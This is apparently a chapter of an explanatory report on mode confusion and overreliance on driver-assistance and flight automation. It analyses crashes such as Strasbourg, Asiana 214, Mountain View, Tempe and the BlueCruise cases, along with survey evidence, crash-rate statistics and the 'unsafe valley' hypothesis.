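In a later study, published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded where 20 Boeing 747 pilots looked during a simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the labels showing the active modes. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a label without taking in what it meant for the flight.

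Mode changes that the pilot did not command are the hardest to notice. A pilot who presses a button knows what should happen and when, so she knows where to look. But an autopilot can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a target altitude or is about to exceed a speed limit, or because the other pilot has entered something. The change may follow from an instruction given several minutes earlier. The pilot then has no cue to look, just as the commuter had none when slush covered her radar. To catch every such change, she would have to keep checking the labels, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

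### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the proper rate.

On the A320, pilots used the same knob and small window to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. A separate button switched between the two modes. An entry of "33" could therefore mean a descent of 3.3 degrees or one of 3,300 feet per minute. The window showed a decimal point for the angle, and labels identified the mode.

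At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,190 feet in a minute. Descending at 3.3 degrees, it loses 5.77% of that distance in height (the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577), or about 880 feet per minute. It takes 68 seconds to lose 1,000 feet at that rate, but only 18 seconds at 3,300 feet per minute.

The French commission that investigated the crash could not determine for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. The commission considered it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely that the control panel had failed. Mode confusion is therefore a likely but unproven explanation, although many accounts present it as fact. The commission also found that the crew was busy lining up with the runway and did not notice other signs of the steep descent, such as the vertical speed reading. Airbus later changed the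 window to show vertical speeds with four digits, so that "3300" no longer resembles "3.3".

If the crew did confuse the modes, they had at least entered the number themselves and could have compared the label with what they meant to do. The pilot in the next case had less information, because the mode that mattered came on as a side effect of something else.

### Asiana 214, 2013

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high as it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The pilot selected a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude, 3,000 feet, was above the aircraft, so the engines began to deliver power for a climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

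In that combination of settings, the autothrottle went into a mode called "hold", in which it was still switched on but no longer moved the levers or controlled the speed. The pilot expected it to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it would have in other modes. The aircraft slowed to 103 knots, although its target speed was 137, and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

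The US National Transportation Safety Board cited both the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed in its finding of probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation, and shortcomings in how Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training explained it, among the contributing factors. The pilot knew that the autothrottle was on but misunderstood what "on" meant in that mode, so a simple on/off light would not have corrected his mistake.

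### Who is driving after the driver brakes?

Drivers have far less training than airline pilots, and the rules for mode changes differ between makes of car. *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. When both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping are active, braking switches off different functions in different brands and models. A driver who has learned the rules in one car may therefore misjudge which functions are still active in another.

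The team also surveyed 838 licence holders online, mostly in the United States and Britain, about a car at Level 2 or Level 3. Respondents said who they would expect to mainly control the steering, the speed and the distance to the car ahead after the driver had braked, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator. For Level 3, they also answered the same question for a takeover request. The table gives the percentage who said "the driver".

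| What happens | Task | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | Steering | 77% | 52% |
| | Distance | 85% | 74% |
| | Speed | 87% | 83% |
| Driver turns the wheel | Steering | 94% | 85% |
| | Distance | 47% | 43% |
| | Speed | 46% | 43% |
| Driver accelerates | Steering | 44% | 41% |
| | Distance | 73% | 67% |
| | Speed | 86% | 82% |
| Car issues a takeover request | All three | Not asked | Over 90% |

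People mostly agreed on who would be in charge of a task when the driver used the pedal or wheel that controls it, but they were divided when she used the other one. After the driver turned the wheel at Level 2, almost half thought she would also be in charge of speed and distance, though in all nine brands the car would still control both. This is the false alarm in the Tesla example, where a driver steers and wrongly assumes she has switched everything off.

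Few respondents seemed to know that they were guessing. On average, fewer than 3% chose "I don't know", although only 229 of the 838 had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Respondents also expected the car to keep doing more of the driving at Level 3 than at Level 2. At Level 3, 40% said they would not have their hands on the wheel after pressing the accelerator, and 5% said the same even after a takeover request.

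The survey measured what people expected from a written description, so these figures are not error rates for actual driving, where the driver has a display and can feel what the car does. The question about who "mainly" performs a task is also ambiguous for lane keeping, since many systems only help the driver to steer. But respondents' confidence suggests that people will not look for information they don't know they lack.

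### Several levels in one car

The road study closest to the commuter's trip is *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), in which 16 people drove a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg. They could use manual driving, Level 2 and what they believed was Level 3, when a driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car. Each person drove for about 45 minutes, with roughly eight minutes of Level 3 and four takeover requests in each direction.

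Three drivers accidentally switched off Level 2 a total of six times by pressing the brake or accelerator. They eventually noticed that it was off but did not understand why. Five drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, although the instructions required them to hold it. Three kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they could have let go. One of these three said they were still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

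After their first takeover request, three drivers were unsure which mode they were in. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, and were ready to supervise it. Instead, the car had switched to manual and was no longer steering. No driver made this mistake at a later request.

The three cases after a takeover request are the clearest evidence of mode confusion, while the hands-off cases are harder to interpret. In two of the 11 hands-off instances, the driver's hands hovered close to the wheel, as if to test what the car could do. Other drivers may have known they were at Level 2 but carried over a habit from Level 3, or may not have understood the instructions. The study had only 16 drivers, who spent little time at Level 3, so it can show which mistakes people make but not how common they will be among owners.

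Drivers who know the car well can also lose track of the active mode. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested a BMW with functions from Level 0 to Level 3 near Düsseldorf. They had read the manual closely but could not tell from it which mode would follow Level 3, and learned only on the road that it was manual driving. On one drive, the car was at Level 3 in slow traffic when the vehicles ahead pulled away, and it issued a takeover request. The test driver, who was taking part in a project on mode confusion, pushed the accelerator to the floor, and nothing happened. His hands were touching the wheel but not gripping it, and under the UN regulation for such systems, the accelerator ends Level 3 only if the driver is also holding the wheel. For a moment he believed that he was driving while the car was still in its automated mode.

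### Displays, sounds and simpler rules

Several of these mistakes would matter less if drivers could see at a glance which mode was active. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, found that some cars made this difficult. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering function was on but not working properly. If there was no sound, a driver watching the road, as Level 2 requires, would probably notice the change only when the car began to drift. Carsten and Martens also doubt that showing the SAE level would help, because it doesn't tell drivers whether the car can change lanes or handle a roundabout.

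Tests of better displays have had mixed results. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, summarises a simulator experiment in which Eom and Lee compared two ways of controlling a car with Level 3 automation. Drivers either moved up or down through the levels step by step or switched steering and speed control on and off separately. Confusion was twice as common with the step-by-step version. This suggests people find it easier to keep track of what the car is doing than of a level number, which fits Carsten and Martens's objection. Monsaingeon and colleagues compared a picture of the car in its surroundings with a display of the automation's status. The picture helped people understand what the system could do, but mode confusion occurred with both.

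The Gothenburg drivers used one display on the way out and another on the way back. To end Level 3, they had to press and hold two buttons. Display A asked them to take over, and display B also told them to press and hold the buttons. Drivers failed to switch Level 3 off properly 16 times with A and three times with B. But all three cases in which drivers were unsure of the mode after a takeover request occurred with B. The instruction helped drivers switch Level 3 off but didn't make clear which mode they would be in afterwards. Some drivers also complained that they had no time to read it.

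Drivers in Wilson and colleagues' study missed an accidental switch-off even though a sound accompanied the change on the display. In Gothenburg, the seat belt tightened gently at each takeover request, and five people said this helped them realise they had to take back control. A tug on the belt can get a driver's attention wherever she is looking, but it doesn't indicate which functions are still on.

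Training can correct drivers' mistaken beliefs about how the modes work. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. Practice may also help, since some of the Gothenburg drivers made a given mistake only once. Others repeated it because the car gave no reason for what had happened, so they had nothing to learn from.

Manufacturers could also give drivers fewer rules to learn. In their survey paper, Kim and colleagues propose that automated functions should always switch off after a takeover request, leaving the driver in manual control. Over 90% of their respondents expected to take over all of the driving after such a request. The rule would still surprise people like the two Gothenburg drivers who expected Level 2 to return, but if every manufacturer adopted it, they would have to learn it only once.

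Having several levels in one car would still cause difficulty even with a consistent rule. In a study by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), people made more mode errors when the car alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when it offered only Level 2. Adding Level 3 to a Level 2 car therefore gives drivers a new way to misjudge Level 2, because they can mistake it for Level 3.

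## When drivers think the car does more than it does

A driver can know which mode her car is in and still expect too much of it. Suppose the commuter has switched on her Level 2 feature and sees the right symbol on the dashboard. She knows that the car is steering and holding its speed, and she assumes that it will also brake for a car that has broken down in her lane. If she is wrong, she can't tell from the symbol, which shows only that the feature is on. She may not discover the mistake for years, until she comes up behind a stationary vehicle at speed.

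In such a case, the assigned, actual and believed divisions of work between driver and car can differ. The assigned division is the one the manufacturer intends, which at Level 2 leaves the driver to watch the road. The actual division is what the driver and the car are doing at a given moment. If the commuter is reading a message, the car is steering and nobody is reliably watching the road. The believed division is what she thinks the car is doing. If she believes it is monitoring for obstacles, she has little reason to watch for them herself.

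Investigators can look up how driving tasks are supposed to be divided between the driver and the car, and data recorders often show much of how they were actually divided. But investigators have to infer what the driver believed from what she did and what she said afterwards. This weakens much of the evidence, because a driver who looks at her phone may misunderstand the car, or may understand it well and take the risk anyway.

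### What a name suggests

People who have never used a driver assistance feature can judge it only by its name, its advertising and what they hear from others. Teoh (2020) studied the effect of the name alone in *What's in a name?*, a paper for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked which activities would be safe while a Level 2 system was on. They told respondents only the system's name, not the make of car. Each person answered for two of five names, so about 800 people answered for each.

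IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other system name. People were also more likely to think that reading a book, texting or looking at the scenery would be safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name, and 6% thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the other names. In a simple random sample of 800, the margin of error for a figure of 48% would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the 15-point gap.

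Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. That is true, but Teoh was asking what the name conveys to people who know nothing else about the system, so owners would have been the wrong sample. A name can also lead people to expect too little. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet according to InsideEVs only 27% of respondents thought this would be safe.

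A 2020 experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to testing advertising. Researchers briefed 90 people on the same Level 2 system, calling it "AutonoDrive" and stressing its benefits to some, and calling it "DriveAssist" and stressing its limits to others. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing's content because both changed together, but buyers usually encounter a name and a sales message together too.

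### What owners learn from use

Owners can judge a system by experience as well as by its name. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a later IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, all Level 2 systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

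Super Cruise therefore ranked highest among owners, although its name had suggested less capability than "Autopilot" to people unfamiliar with the systems. One plausible explanation is that driving hands-free influences what drivers think the car can do more than any name does. But the two groups of owners also differed in age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners under 35. People who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to choose a hands-free system.

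Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, describe how using a car's automation can mislead drivers about what it does. Drivers cannot see how the automation works, so they generalise from a few encounters. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind moving traffic fifty times may conclude that it brakes for all vehicles. She has learned only that it brakes for moving ones, and a stationary car can be much harder for the sensors to handle.

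How the controls respond also affects what drivers think their role is. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that owners of systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in awkward situations than owners of systems that allow some manual steering.

Displays do little to correct a driver's misunderstanding. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said what the assistance features were doing. Almost everyone could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled when a vehicle was ahead but beyond the sensor's range, even if they had received a short briefing on the symbols. The briefing did help people notice that lane centring had become inactive, but many still couldn't say why, and a driver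 who doesn't know why can't predict when it will happen again.

Surveys cannot show how often drivers act on such mistakes. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of vehicles with driver assistance, which found that many were willing to look away or do other things while relying on the technology. The survey researchers thought this might indicate a lack of understanding, but the owners may equally have known that they had to keep watching the road and found it tedious.

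### Mountain View, March 2018

Walter Huang, whose death is Canellas and Haga's main example, was driving his Tesla Model X to work with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. Where an exit ramp splits from US Highway 101 in Mountain View, the diverging lines enclose a wedge of tarmac that can look like a lane. The wedge ended in a concrete barrier with a damaged crash cushion in front of it.

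The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Eight seconds before the crash, the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph (105 km/h). With seven seconds left, it began to steer left, into the wedge. With four seconds left, it was no longer following a car, and a second later it began to speed up from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the barrier at about 71 mph. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and neither Huang nor the car braked or steered away.

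Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance system to detect a crash cushion. Huang had been playing a game on his phone. Tesla's public statement mentioned "multiple warnings", but the car had last told him to put his hands on the wheel more than 15 minutes before the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was both the limits of the system, which steered the car into the wedge, and Huang's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

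Huang had told his wife that the car had steered towards this same barrier before, so he knew about the fault and where it occurred, yet he was not watching when he reached it. He would have learned nothing new from a clearer name for the system or a better manual. He seems not to have expected the fault to matter at that moment.

### Tempe, March 2018

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber was developing the car to drive without a human. Because a level reflects design intent, the prototype counted as highly automated, but its test driver had to monitor the driving at least as closely as a Level 2 driver must.

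The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to be off when Uber's software was driving.

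The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its test drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, and no advertising had led her to believe she didn't have to. But professionals can become complacent too. Bloomfield and colleagues give another reason why test drivers may become less effective as testing goes on. Engineers fix the faults that drivers notice most easily, so the remaining faults are the hardest for a person to spot.

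### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) provides the most detailed record of what drivers were looking at. In each of two crashes eight days apart, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at motorway speed with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, switched on. In BlueCruise's hands-free mode, which works only on motorways that Ford has approved, the driver may let go of the wheel while a camera checks that she is looking at the road.

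Ford deliberately designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, needless braking. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, detects vehicles at any speed the car can reach, according to the owner's manual. But Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. The manual did not state the 65 mph limit, so a driver who had read all of it could still have believed that the car would brake.

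| Seconds before impact | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 26 | Alert to look at the road (29) | Alert to look at the road (26) |
| About 12 | Stationary Honda comes into clear view | |
| 8 | Second alert | |
| 5 to 0 | Driver looks at the centre screen for 4 seconds in all and at the road for 1 | Camera system records the driver as looking ahead; stationary Hyundai could be in view, unless traffic hides it |
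| 2.0 to 1.8 | | Car tracks a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved round the Hyundai |
| 0.4 | | Car detects the stationary Hyundai, with too little confidence to brake |
| 0.2 to 0 | | Car requests a collision warning |
| 0 | Impact at 74.7 mph, no braking | Impact at 72.4 mph, no braking |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB estimated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's monitoring system alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds straight, and a 0.2-second glance at the road could restart the count. The system therefore recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until he hit the Honda. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about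 all." The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in the middle lane.

The Philadelphia crash killed two people, one of whom had stopped to help the other. The camera's last picture of the Ford's driver showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position, and the system classed his gaze as on the windshield when he was looking straight at the phone. The Ford was going about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise did not require the driver to turn on the function that adjusts cruising speed to the limit, and even that function allowed her to set a speed 20 mph above the limit.

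The NTSB blamed both crashes on drivers who failed to respond because they relied too much on the automation and became distracted. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash, because that driver was sober, had driven the car for nearly 12,000 miles and showed afterwards that he understood the system. The board estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, when the legal limit was 0.08. A driver that drunk who is looking at her phone might well have crashed without any automation, and the board never interviewed her. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date.

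Ford responded that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. Ford is right about how the work is divided between driver and car, but the monitoring failed in both cars. The NTSB recommended that Ford make the monitoring count repeated short glances and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight, and that BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which, unlike the NTSB, makes rules, to set similar monitoring requirements for all new cars with Level 2 capability. NHTSA has opened its own investigation of BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto.

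### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and concentrated on 467 that fell into recognisable patterns. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

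It concluded that weak checks on the driver, combined with a system that would operate almost anywhere, had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It also criticised the name, which in its view suggested that the driver was not in control.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver. Because crashes continued, NHTSA opened a new inquiry within months into whether the update had worked. The 956 crashes are strong evidence that inattentive drivers hit visible obstacles with Autopilot on. But NHTSA did not compare them with miles driven with the system on, or with crashes in similar cars without it, so they do not give a crash rate.

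### Courts and regulators in late 2026

The 2025 verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided blame between the driver and the company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

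In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. Under the SAE definitions, McGee alone had the duty to watch the road. The jury evidently did not think this made him solely to blame, an outcome Canellas and Haga had thought possible.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state, but the department dropped the suspension in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. China had introduced a broader restriction in April 2025, when its industry ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver-assistance features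 as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. A few weeks earlier, three people had died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance until seconds before the crash.

Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can follow a route through city streets, but the driver must still watch the road. The Swedish news report *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from Dagens PS, says that Tesla has renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" as it seeks approval in the European Union. The evidence on names suggests that the new name will give newcomers a more accurate first impression. Nobody has shown that renaming a system prevents crashes, and the owner survey gives some reason to doubt that a new name changes much for people who use the system every day.

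NHTSA has several open investigations of this system, including one that began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes another investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, which NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It concerns whether the cameras detect when glare or dust reduces their view, and whether the car then warns the driver in time.

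On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, and drivers have an obvious motive to blame the car. If he was telling the truth, the car's driver monitoring failed to respond to a sleeping driver almost three years after the Autopilot recall. NHTSA is also examining a fatal crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas. In that case too, the driver told deputies that driving assistance was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

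### Do assisted miles have fewer crashes?

Manufacturers reply that individual crashes are weak evidence about overall safety, and that cars crash less often when their assistance is on. Tesla, which publishes the best-known figures, reported that in the second quarter of 2025 there was one crash for every 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot in use, compared with one for every 963,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and one for every 702,000 miles for all cars in the United States. By these figures, Autopilot miles look about seven times safer than other Tesla miles.

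The biggest problem with this comparison is that it doesn't account for road type. Drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads because they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that assistance has no effect. If 95% of assisted miles but only 20% of manual miles are on motorways, cars will crash once every 3.5 million assisted miles and once every 1.2 million manual miles, so assistance will appear to make driving three times safer. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for road type, much of the apparent benefit disappeared.

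Even on the same motorway, a driver may switch the feature off in heavy rain or a confusing work zone, so the harder miles count as manual. The comparison with all American cars is also flawed because the average car on the road is much older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes. Tesla owners are not a cross-section of drivers, and the IIHS survey shows that even the users of rival Level 2 systems differ in age. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint goes off, whereas the national figure is based on crashes reported to the police, many of them too minor to set one off. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, so the company cannot improve its figures by having the system switch off just before impact.

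Tesla's critics can misuse crash counts in the same way. Since July 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while most manufacturers had reported fewer than 32 each. But Tesla's cars automatically send the company data after a crash, which is how it learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called to ask about it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, so it cannot show which company's system is safest.

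A fairer test compares similar cars with and without Level 2 automation. The NTSB cites an IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino (2024) that did this for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The comparison cars had crash avoidance functions such as emergency braking but no Level 2 system. After Cicchino allowed for differences such as better headlights, the cars with Level 2 did not have lower crash rates. IIHS and the NTSB both take this to mean that partial automation is a convenience, not a safety feature.

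That is a reasonable reading, but the method could easily miss a real effect. The study compared cars by whether they had the feature, regardless of whether it was on when they crashed. If 10% of owners' crashes would normally happen on the miles where they use the system, one that halved the risk on those miles would cut total crashes by only 5%, and one that raised the risk by half would add only 5%. The systems studied were also early ones. The study is therefore strong evidence against the sevenfold benefit implied by Tesla's figures, at least for these two makes, but it doesn't show whether a modern Level 2 system makes a motorway journey slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. To find out, researchers need to know how many miles people drive with each system on, and on which roads. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report those miles, but NHTSA still collects only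 the crashes.

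## The unsafe valley of automation

Nobody yet knows whether Level 2 automation makes motorway driving slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. Many researchers suspect that cars with intermediate levels of automation are the riskiest, because they leave the driver with too little to do but still depend on her. Frank Flemisch and six colleagues named this idea in a 2017 book chapter, "Uncanny and Unsafe Valley of Assistance and Automation". The subtitle describes the chapter as a "first sketch", and the idea is still closer to a hypothesis than to a measured curve.

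### From eerie robots to unsafe cars

The idea of a valley comes from robotics. In a short essay, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori (1970) proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, up to a point. They find an almost human robot eerie, and their liking recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Plotted against human likeness, liking rises to a first peak, falls into the "uncanny valley" and then rises again. One of Mori's examples was an artificial hand that looks real until someone shakes it and finds it cold and limp. The essay appeared in an obscure journal, and few people noticed it for years.

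Flemisch and his co-authors kept the shape of the curve but plotted safety against the amount of automation. Safety rises while the car only assists the driver, falls where the car still needs a driver who has stopped paying full attention, and rises again once the car no longer needs a driver.

The eerie robots in Mori's valley make people uneasy, which warns them that something is wrong, but an unsafe car may be very pleasant to use. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) asked drivers in a simulator to rate four settings with different amounts of automation. The drivers readily accepted the most automated setting, but when its automation later failed, every driver who had to take over left the road.

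Mori advised robot designers to aim for the first peak rather than risk the valley to reach the second. Flemisch and colleagues similarly suggested in 2008, before they had the valley metaphor, that automation that keeps the driver involved might strike a better balance than full automation.

The design researcher Donald Norman had described the danger without drawing the curve. He argued in 1990 that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". In a later essay, he explained that supervisors may see the automation work for thousands of hours, so a failure surprises them, and they have to struggle back into the loop before they can diagnose it.

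Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, illustrates the unsafe valley with three imaginary robotic cars. One makes the right decision 99% of the time, so its driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. Another is right 100% of the time, so its driver can safely relax. The dangerous car is right 99.99% of the time. Its driver has to intervene only one day in a hundred, so she stops watching the road, even though errors are still far too common for that to be safe.

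### Three claims under one name

People use "unsafe valley" for three different claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The best-known claim is that safety dips at intermediate levels of automation. Lu and colleagues, summarizing the chapter, write that the greatest hazard may lie at the levels where a person has to monitor the car, rather than at the highest levels, because people cannot stay vigilant for long. In SAE terms, this hazard mainly concerns Level 2. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure safety at at least three points: before the dip, in it and beyond it.

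A designer might worry more that an unsafe design lies very close to a safe one. In 2008, Flemisch and colleagues described a lane keeping system that supplied about 80% of the force needed to stay on the road. The driver had to supply the other 20%, so she had to keep steering. Raising 80% to 100% is a small engineering change and makes the car more comfortable, but it removes the task that kept her attentive. Such a sudden drop in safety could occur at several points between manual and full automation, whether or not safety dips in the middle. A software update could cause one overnight. To test for one, researchers need to compare only two neighbouring designs.

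Flemisch's group also applies the idea of the valley to particular moments in a journey. *Human System Integration at System Limits and System Failure of Cooperatively Interacting Automobiles* (2019) uses the term "dangerous valleys" in discussing what happens when the automation reaches its limits or fails. The danger at such moments is a control deficit, where the human and the machine together cannot carry out the task safely.

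In *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch (2022) draw the abilities of the driver and the car as two areas. A transition is safe if the areas overlap, as in a change from highly to partially automated driving, where the car keeps steering while the driver begins to supervise. If the car goes straight to manual driving, a gap can open between the areas. For example, if the car can cope for four more seconds but the driver needs seven to get ready, neither can drive safely for three seconds. Lu and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which neither the driver nor the automation is steering, or neither is controlling the speed. They do not count this as a driving state, because nobody is doing the driving.

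The claims are related, since a design that produces many more control deficits than its neighbour will also be less safe. But control deficits can happen at any level of automation, such as when the driver of a manually driven car faints. If every resulting crash is attributed to the valley, the concept could be used to explain any such crash afterwards, but not to predict one. The claims about a dip and about neighbouring designs are more useful because measurements could prove them wrong.

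### The scissor

Flemisch explains the valley as a widening "scissor" between overtrust, which grows as people use more automation, and their ability to take over, which declines.

The commuter who checks the road less and less goes through both changes. Her car has not changed since the first week, but she now expects more of it and is less ready to take over from it.

These changes also reinforce each other. As she trusts the car more, she looks up less, so she misses the small mistakes that might have made her more cautious, such as late braking or a wobble between the lane lines.

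The decline in ability has good experimental support. People who supervise automation look away more, lose situation awareness and tend to do worse when it fails. The 2008 simulator experiment also showed how much attention automation frees for other tasks. People searching for targets on a side screen completed an average of 6.6 searches while driving manually and 35.2 in the most automated setting, which they also found less mentally demanding. They had been asked to do the searches, so the figures are not evidence of overtrust.

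There is less evidence that overtrust grows with the level of automation. Overtrust is the amount by which trust exceeds what the machine can do, and a better machine deserves more trust. In Parasuraman's experiments on complacency, people supervised a better and a worse monitoring routine about equally badly. If their checking reflected their trust, they trusted both routines about equally, and so overtrusted the worse one more. Improving the routine would then have reduced overtrust. The claim that overtrust grows is therefore more convincing for months of driving the same car than for a move from one level of automation to the next.

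### Five drivers against five

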